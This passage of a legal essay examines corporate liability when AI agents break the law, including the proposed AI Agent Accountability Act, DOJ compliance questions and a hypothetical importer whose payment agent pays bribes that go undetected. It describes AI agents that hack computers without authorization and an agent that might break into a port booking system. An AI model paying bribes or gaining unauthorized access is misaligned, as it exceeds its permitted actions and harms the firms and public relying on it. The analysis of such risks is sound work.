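Prosecutors are now supposed to ask how a company assesses how AI affects its ability to obey the criminal law, and how it limits unintended consequences. If the company uses AI in its business, they ask whether controls ensure that the AI is reliable and serves only its intended purposes. They also ask what baseline of human decision-making the company compares the AI with, who is accountable for the AI, and how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with the company's values.

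The importer would struggle with most of these questions. Its four bribes a month go undetected indefinitely, so it cannot answer the one about speed. It would also struggle with the question of whether a company spends much more on technology for finding business than on technology for finding risks. The importer has that imbalance because it bought an agent capable of making 4,000 payments a month and nothing to check them with.

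These questions matter only once prosecutors have a crime to charge. If nobody at the importer had a guilty state of mind and no accounting rule applied, bad answers could not make the importer guilty of anything.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced a bill about AI agents that hack, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Current law is poorly suited to such agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the present statute to charge these hacks.

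Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, disagreed. He told Johnson that only the company involved in the first such hack could say it had not known what its agents might do. But a company's knowledge that agents sometimes hack is evidence that it was reckless, not that it knew a particular agent was entering a particular computer without permission.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. Developers who knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

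The test for operators is odd because software has no state of mind and so cannot be reckless in the legal sense. The sensible reading is that the operator must have been reckless in deploying the agent. Hawley supported this reading in an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Unless the final wording makes this clear, defendants can easily argue that nobody was reckless.

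The test for developers is easier for prosecutors to meet than the one for operators. "Had reason to know" is constructive knowledge, so a developer could be guilty of a crime even if nobody there had thought about hacking. A deployer like the importer would benefit from the operator test.

None of this would apply to the importer's bribes, because the bill extends a hacking statute and paying a broker from the importer's own account involves no unauthorized access to a computer. The bill could apply if the importer's agent broke into the port's booking system to move a stuck container up the queue, but not if the agent paid someone at the port to move it up.

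The bill is not yet law. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) doubted that any such proposal would get far so late in the present Congress. On November 9, Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) noted that there was no federal statute on liability for AI agents. On November 18, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed the bill among proposals that the next Congress could take up. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

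It could still serve as a model. If a statute punished firms that knowingly ran an agent with open-ended payment authority and were reckless about bribes, the managers who rejected the two-port review would risk liability, but a manager who had never thought of bribery would not. Covering her case would require a duty like the FCPA's controls rule, which applies whatever anyone suspected.

### Whether it is fair to punish the failure

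RedState opposes Hawley's proposal, arguing that only the people who commit a crime should answer for it. It compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars. The comparison is partly apt for developers, who sell a product that strangers then use, but it fits deployers badly. The importer chose the broker, paid him with its own money and got its goods sooner because of the bribe. The importer is more like the owner of a delivery company who never asks how the drivers keep meeting impossible deadlines.

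Still, the British offenses make a firm's guilt depend on what someone else did. Suppose two importers leave their logs unread, and one happens to have a corrupt broker. Only that importer has broken the law, though both were equally careless. The FCPA's controls rule avoids this element of luck because it applies to both companies, if they are listed, whether or not anyone pays a bribe. In practice the difference is smaller, because regulators seldom examine a company's controls until something has gone wrong.

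Another worry is that these duties will label firms as criminals for acts that nobody there intended. At a Congressional Internet Caucus event described by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, participants warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law. Their warning is a good reason not to apply willful blindness to every firm that leaves a log unread. It also supports creating separate monitoring offenses, because convicting a firm of failing to prevent bribery does not label it a briber. Where such offenses exist, a court that wants to hold a careless firm responsible is less tempted to pretend that the firm knew.

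The objection about burden is more serious. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems. A duty to monitor need not require a person to approve every payment, which would defeat the purpose of many agents. The importer could have software choose a sample of its payments to intermediaries for a person to check.

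Much of the expense of monitoring is fixed, so the cost per payment is a poor measure of the burden on a small firm. A business with ten employees must still decide who reviews the payments, write down what that person should look for and configure the software. It also has little power to pass the risk to its supplier. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes made by the provider's AI.

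Exempting small firms, as the UK's fraud offense does, would solve this problem but would leave many corrupt payments uncovered. A small importer can hire a corrupt broker as easily as a large importer can. The British bribery offense has no size limit, and in 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, after it reported its own managing director's bribes. Skansen argued that a business of its size, run from a single open-plan office, did not need elaborate procedures. By the time of the trial, the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

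Skansen's conviction is hard to defend as a way to encourage small companies to report bribes. A better rule would keep small firms within the duty but require much less of them. If a firm's agent pays three brokers, it might be enough for the firm to approve each broker beforehand and read a few invoices every month. Requiring a full written compliance program would cost more and might achieve less. TD Bank's program looked adequate on paper, according to the IRS, but 92% of the bank's transaction volume went unmonitored.
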